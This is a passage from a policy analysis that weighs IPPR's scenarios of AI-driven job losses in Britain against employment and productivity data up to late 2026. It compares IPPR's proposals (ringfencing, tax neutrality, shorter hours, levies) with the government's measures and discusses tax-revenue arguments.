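Only Britain had the NICs rise, so it can't have caused the fall in early-career employment in the American payroll study that the UK government reviewed. But American interest rates had also gone up, and the Danish study in the same review found no effect of AI on pay or hours. It is therefore plausible that AI is partly responsible for a slowdown in junior office hiring in Britain, but the foreign studies don't show how large that slowdown is.

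### The changes beside IPPR's here-and-now scenarios

Few British firms have integrated AI into their systems, so the right comparison for these years is with here-and-now AI. The table compares IPPR's scenarios with the estimates derived above from the Decision Maker Panel.

| Estimate | Jobs | Share of 33 million |
|---|---|---|
| IPPR, worst case | 1.5 million | 4.5% |
| IPPR, central scenario | 545,000 | 1.7% |
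| Firms' expectations for the next three years | 450,000 | 1.4% |
| Past three years, if the whole AI productivity gain went into fewer jobs | 165,000 | 0.5% |
| Firms' reports of the effect so far | Close to none | Close to 0% |

Unemployment gives another check that does not depend on what firms believe about AI. It rose from 3.9 per cent in the quarter of data that IPPR used to 4.6 per cent in July to September 2026, an increase of about 240,000 people. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, which it clearly did not, that would be less than half the job losses in IPPR's central scenario. However, the unemployment figures do not include people who have given up looking for work.

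IPPR's best case, in which no jobs are lost, is therefore closest to what has happened to employment, but the productivity gains in that scenario have not arrived. If workers did 11 per cent of tasks 50 per cent faster, as IPPR assumed, output per worker would rise by 5.5 per cent, but firms report a rise of only 0.5 per cent. Limited adoption explains only part of the gap. If a third of firms had achieved the 5.5 per cent gain and the rest nothing, the average would still be 1.8 per cent. Most users seem to save much less time than IPPR assumed, or to spend the saved time on something that does not show up in output.

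IPPR set no date for its scenarios, so a small effect by late 2026 does not refute them. If the firms' expectations proved correct, Britain would be most of the way to the central scenario by about 2029, although integrated AI would have caused some of the effect by then.

IPPR predicted the kind of change more accurately than its size. Its press release had warned that firms would hire fewer young people, and weaker hiring is the one effect of AI that the Bank of England's business contacts consistently describe. The people affected are hard to count because employers do not announce the hires they decide not to make, and rejected applicants rarely learn whether AI played a part.

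Low redundancies also don't rule out job losses, because employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. A firm that loses one person in ten each year and replaces only half of them shrinks by 5 per cent in a year without any layoffs, which is more than IPPR's worst case for here-and-now AI. The better evidence that this has not happened across Britain is that the number of employees has fallen by less than half a per cent in a year, mostly in work that AI barely affects.

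## Government action: what IPPR asked for and what has been done

The British government has mostly responded to the risk of job losses by offering people AI training and paying for research. IPPR asked for both, but it also wanted the government to influence what employers do with the time that AI saves, and the government has done very little about that.

### The job-centric industrial strategy of 2024

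Jung and Srinivasa Desikan proposed a "job-centric industrial strategy for AI" with three aims: to protect existing jobs, to create new ones and help people move into them, and to cushion the effects if employers need fewer workers overall. They thought Britain would probably need a new central institution to coordinate the strategy. They listed options and left the detailed design for later work.

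Their most unusual proposal is ringfencing, for which they suggest five kinds of task that should keep a human involved:

- work that depends on trust, such as mentoring and negotiation
- moral judgement, as in social work
- artistic expression
- high-stakes decisions, such as diagnoses and court rulings
- new problems in changing conditions, such as emergency response

Businesses, unions, policymakers and perhaps citizens' juries would first agree on why a task needs a person. Each organisation would then design its work around those tasks, which might mean keeping some specialist data away from AI companies. A public body would track the changes across the economy, and organisations would revise any arrangements that did not work. The government would support the process with tax incentives, regulation and spending on skills.

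Ringfencing would still allow AI to help with these tasks. A hospital could use AI to read a scan as long as a doctor checked the diagnosis and gave it to the patient. Ringfencing would probably do little to reduce the 7.9 million figure, because IPPR's instructions to GPT-4 had already excluded many of the tasks on the ringfencing list from the count. Typing, payroll and data entry were counted, but they are not on the list. Ringfencing makes more sense as preparation for IPPR's last phase, in which people might come to accept an avatar as a teacher or doctor.

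Citing a 2023 book by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also argue that the British tax system favours automation. Suppose a firm can pay an administrator £31,000 a year or buy software that does the same work for £33,000. The administrator is cheaper until employers' National Insurance adds £3,900 to the wage. The software is then £1,900 cheaper, and the firm automates purely because of the tax. Lowering the tax on wages, or adding a similar one to software, would remove that incentive.

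Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also suggest "augmentation subsidies", which are harder to design because the government would need to know what each firm would otherwise have done. For example, a firm could qualify by keeping its four personal assistants and using AI to help them support sixteen managers instead of twelve. But if it was going to hire the four extra managers anyway, it would have needed at least one more assistant without AI, so the subsidy would reward it for hiring fewer people.

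### New jobs, shorter hours and taxes on the gains

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan first propose creating jobs in green industries, where more of the work is manual and therefore less exposed to AI. They cite an estimate by the Climate Change Committee, the government's climate advisers, that these industries could add up to 725,000 jobs by 2030. That is about a sixth of the 4.4 million jobs lost in their central scenario, and they accept that it may not be enough. Many displaced office workers would also lack the skills for manual and technical work.

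IPPR also proposes, as a thought experiment, an industrial strategy for "social occupations", in which at least 40 per cent of the work is interpersonal. Examples include social workers, mental health nurses and sports coaches. Social care has many vacancies that employers can't fill because the pay is low. IPPR would use subsidies or tax incentives to improve pay and conditions, create clearer routes to promotion, and have a National Employment Service guide people into the work. This may be the best idea in the programme, because Britain needs more carers whether or not AI displaces anyone. It would also be expensive, since the state pays for much of the care.

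Shorter hours are a way to share out the remaining work. In IPPR's worst case, firms need 24 per cent less labour to produce the same output. If everybody worked 24 per cent less, a five-day week would shrink to 3.8 days and nobody would have to lose a job. Output would not fall, so in principle pay would not have to either. But most of the saved hours would be in offices, so administrators could get a shorter week while bricklayers did not. Employers would also have to give up a saving they could otherwise keep as profit, which is why IPPR suggests tax incentives or stronger labour law.

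Finally, the government could tax the gains from automation, through specific AI taxes or a wealth tax, and spend the money on a wider safety net, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Jung and Srinivasa Desikan note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a wealth tax in 2021. They accept that any such tax must leave firms a reason to innovate.

### IPPR's proposals of 2026

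Two years later, Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, widened the programme from jobs to AI policy in general. They write that Britain and the EU have concentrated on growing their AI industries and paid too little attention to what the technology is for. They propose "AI directionism", which means steering AI towards particular public benefits. Earlier IPPR research had found that 85 per cent of AI applications were aimed at general process improvements and only 15 per cent at specific problems in specific sectors. Powell and Jung are also unimpressed by many of the public projects so far, including one that converts text to British spelling.

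IPPR's report recommends that governments place AI experts in schools, hospitals and councils, use public purchasing to encourage more ambitious products, and clarify who is liable when AI makes a mistake. It also repeats the 2024 call for incentives that favour augmentation. IPPR's press release for the report (2026) adds that the government should pass on to the public any windfall from its own AI investments. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, this would return some of it to the public.

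The investments are currently far too small for that. Powell puts the government's spending on sovereign AI, meaning AI capability under British control, at £500 million, and the Treasury announced another £60 million for its Sovereign AI Fund in October 2026. Even if all £560 million went into shares and their value grew tenfold, the profit would be about £5 billion, or a one-off payment of roughly £150 for each person in work. The idea has some support in the governing party, where the Labour MP Liam Byrne argues for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*).

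In May 2026 IPPR proposed a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers and unions about it, in order to strengthen workers' bargaining power. Half of the workers it surveyed said they had no say in decisions about AI at work, and one in five said AI was making their job worse. Employers could still cut jobs over workers' objections, because the duty would not give workers a veto. If employers also had to report their use of AI to the government, the duty would help researchers, who currently struggle to find out which employers use AI and for what.

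The second proposal is a worker support levy, which IPPR describes as an auto-enrolled system that pays into a shared fund for training and representation. Presumably it would work like a workplace pension, which covers people unless they opt out. A hypothetical levy of 0.1 per cent on total British pay of roughly £1,030 billion would raise about £1 billion a year. But if employers paid it as a percentage of wages, it would make people slightly more expensive relative to software, the bias IPPR wants to remove. A levy on profits or AI spending would avoid this.

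The third is *portable benefits*, meaning income support, training and basic protections that workers keep when they change jobs. Workers could choose how to spend their own funds, for example on a course or legal advice. This would suit freelance translators and others with no single employer to consult them. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, supported the general approach in IPPR's release. The TUC has its own similar five-point strategy, which includes stronger collective bargaining over new technology.

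### The government's record, January 2025 to December 2026

IPPR welcomed the government's first major step, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which promised large investments in computing infrastructure. In IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Jung said the government had "fired the starting gun" on giving AI more strategic direction, and repeated the figure of eight million jobs. IPPR was less enthusiastic by April 2026, when Powell and Jung classed the plan as mainly about accelerating AI, with some elements aimed at directing it, and called policy in general "too timid".

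The AI and Future of Work Unit followed in January 2026, the same month as the government's assessment of AI and the labour market. On 8 June the government launched the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), which absorbed the unit and its work programme (UK government, *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, 2026). The institute's chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and co-author of the book IPPR had cited on taxes and automation. Johnson can supply evidence for a tax change, but he cannot make one because the institute is "not a policy-setting body".

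The AIEI should have better data than IPPR did. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI, and LinkedIn will provide data on skills and jobs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also promised to collaborate. These four know more than anyone about how people use their models, but they also have a stake in what the institute concludes.

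The institute's research plan, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (UK government, 2026), notes that most estimates measure which tasks AI might be able to do, and that existing models rely on untested assumptions about adoption, demand and how workers move between jobs. IPPR's scenarios have the same weaknesses. The AIEI plans to study how firms actually use AI, what conditions would make it "pro-worker", and how it could affect the public finances.

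Also in June, the government launched a £200 million fund to improve AI skills and help businesses adopt the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). It also published AI adoption plans for key sectors, which the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) describes as having "a pro-worker approach". The plans are recommendations from independent advisers, so employers don't have to follow them.

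After becoming prime minister in July, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one of the AIEI's two parent departments, and Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). On 24 July Burnham launched an AI Taskforce, led by Narayan and chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Its remit is to transform public services and increase growth (Cabinet Office (2026), in *AI to power change at the heart of government*), and does not include protecting jobs.

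In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced £10 million a year for research into how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. The same package included £415 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the Budget, Healey gave the AIEI an extra £23 million, or about 70p for each person in work. This is probably the same money counted over a little more than two years.

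Ministers listed their main measures on 30 November in a written parliamentary answer (Fookes and Western, 2026, in *Labour Market*). Every adult can take free AI training through the AI Skills Boost programme, and the government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, about three in ten people now in work. The government says it is supporting more than 400,000 young people through TechFirst, another training programme, and is developing new apprenticeships and AI placements through its Jobs Guarantee.

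### IPPR's list and the government's measures

The middle column of the table shows how soon Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expected each of their 2024 policies to have an effect.

| IPPR's proposal | Expected effect | Closest government measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ringfencing | Medium term | No counterpart |
| Taxes that favour augmentation | Short term | No counterpart; employers' National Insurance went up |
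| Green and care jobs | Medium term | Green investment, but for other reasons |
| Retraining | Long term | AI Skills Boost, TechFirst and the Jobs Guarantee |
| Shorter hours | Short term | No counterpart |
| Taxes on gains from automation | Medium term | No tax; the AIEI will study public finances |
| Central institution | Not given | AIEI for research, AI Taskforce for strategy |
| AI engineers in public services (2026) | Not given | A project in Liverpool |
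| Sharing AI windfalls (2026) | Not given | Sovereign AI Fund, but no public dividend |
| Duty to consult, levy and portable benefits (2026) | Not given | No counterpart; the AIEI will talk to unions |

The government has done most on retraining, the only policy that IPPR expected to take effect in the long term. It has introduced no equivalent of the two policies IPPR expected to work soonest, tax changes and shorter hours. On tax, it moved in the opposite direction by raising employers' National Insurance, which made workers more expensive to employ but did not change the price of software.

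IPPR wanted one central institution to coordinate policies for protecting jobs. Two bodies each cover part of that role, but neither has the task of coordinating them. The AIEI studies the effect of AI on workers but does not set policy, while the Taskforce directs AI policy with a remit for growth and public services.

IPPR imagined AI engineers working inside schools, hospitals and councils across the country. In November 2026 the government did something similar on a small scale, sending some of its AI engineers to the Liverpool City Region to build tools that guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training (Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026)).

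### Can training do the job alone?

The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, argues for more training. Its research, summarised by Grant (2026) in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, found that AI could raise British productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035 but that the workforce does not yet have the skills to achieve this. A quarter of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11 per cent of small ones. The institute wants the government to improve leadership skills, make technical qualifications more flexible, and give employers better information and stronger incentives to train people.

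One such incentive is a Skills Tax Credit for employers, reported by Woollacott (2026) in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*. A tax credit typically lets a firm subtract part of a cost from its tax bill. This one would make investing in staff cheaper relative to buying software, which would partly address IPPR's complaint about the tax system. The article's headline misleadingly presents the £80 billion as a return on training. Grant describes it as the potential gain from AI, with skills as one of the conditions.

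In *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis*, University of Bath researchers Mughal and Zafar (2026) argue that the government is treating a shortage of jobs as a problem with education. They cite an interim review by Alan Milburn, a former Labour minister, which found that 84 per cent of young people not in education, employment or training wanted work, education or training, and 15 per cent already had a degree. They also cite research showing that the number of graduates has grown faster than the number of highly skilled jobs. They welcome better technical education and closer links between schools and employers, but write that technical education "cannot create labour demand".

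This objection applies particularly to training in AI. Suppose all four personal assistants take a free course and learn to save a quarter of their week. If the employer still has only twelve managers, it now needs only three assistants and can cut the fourth job. Firms name a lack of skills as their main barrier to adopting AI, so a successful training programme should speed up adoption, whether or not there is enough demand to keep everyone employed.

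Training can still create jobs when a shortage of skilled staff is all that stops a firm from growing. It can also help someone leave a shrinking occupation for one with vacancies, but a displaced secretary needs a course in care work or accounting more than one in writing AI prompts. Free AI training for 10 million people therefore mostly helps people who keep their jobs.

The Jobs Guarantee comes closer to answering Mughal and Zafar because a placement gives someone a job. But ministers describe it as a scheme for young people, so it offers nothing to a 55-year-old secretary. Employers may also choose not to keep people on after the AI placements end.

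### Darren Jones on tax revenue

The former cabinet minister Darren Jones has made the question of who pays for this central to the debate within Labour. In September 2026 he warned that AI could reduce tax revenue and increase demand for welfare if it eliminated jobs faster than new ones appeared, as IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reports. He developed the argument in the John P Mackintosh Memorial Lecture in Haddington on 30 November.

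Jones starts from Labour's economic bargain of almost 70 years, which is to grow the economy, tax the proceeds fairly and spend the money on public services. That bargain depends on wages, because workers pay tax on them and spend the rest. Jones cites Windfall Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, costing up to £50 billion in lost tax revenue and up to £20 billion in extra welfare. At the upper end, the total is more than the 2025–26 defence budget.

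Jones also says that some businesses are considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with younger, cheaper workers who are better at using AI. IPPR, by contrast, expected entry-level workers to suffer first. Jones's account is only an anecdote, but it is a reason not to direct all the help at the young.

The tax figure is plausible. The Windfall Trust's upper estimates imply about £7,100 in lost tax and £2,900 in extra welfare spending per affected worker. At 2025–26 rates, a person on £31,000 pays about £5,200 in income tax and National Insurance, and their employer pays another £3,900, making £9,100 in total.

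But the government can recover some of the lost revenue by taxing what the employer saves. If the firm keeps the whole £34,900 cost of the job as taxable profit, corporation tax at 25 per cent brings in about £8,700, nearly as much as the government lost. If it spends £20,000 of the saving on software from a company that pays its taxes abroad, the tax brings in only about £3,700. So the loss of revenue depends heavily on what employers do with the savings, as well as on how many people lose their jobs.

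That gives more weight to Jones's other warning, that Britain could become a "sophisticated customer of American technology", generating wealth that other countries then tax. Jones wants Britain to create its own AI products and make the transition "pro-worker", and rejects both switching AI off and leaving it to the market. The passage on AI in the published lecture doesn't propose a particular tax.

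IPPR has published more specific ideas about revenue. In the summer of 2026, the political scientist Ben Ansell wrote a discussion paper for it on how Britain could pay for an ageing population. Ansell (2026), in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, recalls that newspapers attacked a minor proposal to tax the wealthiest working pensioners slightly more and ignored the larger question of what to do if AI erodes the tax base. One answer, probably from that discussion paper, is a tax on *tokens*, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use (McElroy (2026), in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*).

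### Would taxing automation or ringfencing tasks slow growth?

Both policies could slow productivity growth, and IPPR's model gives a rough estimate of the cost of ringfencing. In the earlier example, ringfencing lowered average exposure by ten percentage points and saved about a million jobs in the worst case. In the best case, the same change would reduce the gain in GDP from £305 billion to about £253 billion. A government would have to decide on ringfencing before it knew which case would occur.

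The calculation leaves out the quality of the work. If a patient is better off hearing a diagnosis from a doctor, the extra time is not wasted, even though it lowers measured productivity. Which tasks the government reserves for people also matters. Requiring a person to type up minutes would be expensive and pointless, but keeping a person responsible for court rulings would cost little and has obvious benefits.

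Taxes on automation differ in the same way. In the example of the £33,000 software, ending the tax advantage would not reduce productivity, because the firm was paying more for the same work. The argument for a neutral tax system is therefore strong even for someone who expects no job losses. Going further and taxing software that really is cheaper than a person would give up some of the gains from AI to keep people in work.

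A token tax would also apply equally to AI use that augments workers and use that displaces them. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes and see more patients could use as many tokens as a firm that has just dismissed its bookkeepers. The tax would discourage both uses, in a country where only about a third of firms use AI. As AI got cheaper, a fixed charge per token would become larger relative to the price, while a percentage tax would raise less per token.

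A tax on profits or wealth avoids most of this, because firms pay only once they have gained something, however they use AI. The government also doesn't need to forecast job losses, because the tax raises little if the gains never come. But Britain can tax only profits and wealth within its jurisdiction, and many of the companies selling AI are American.
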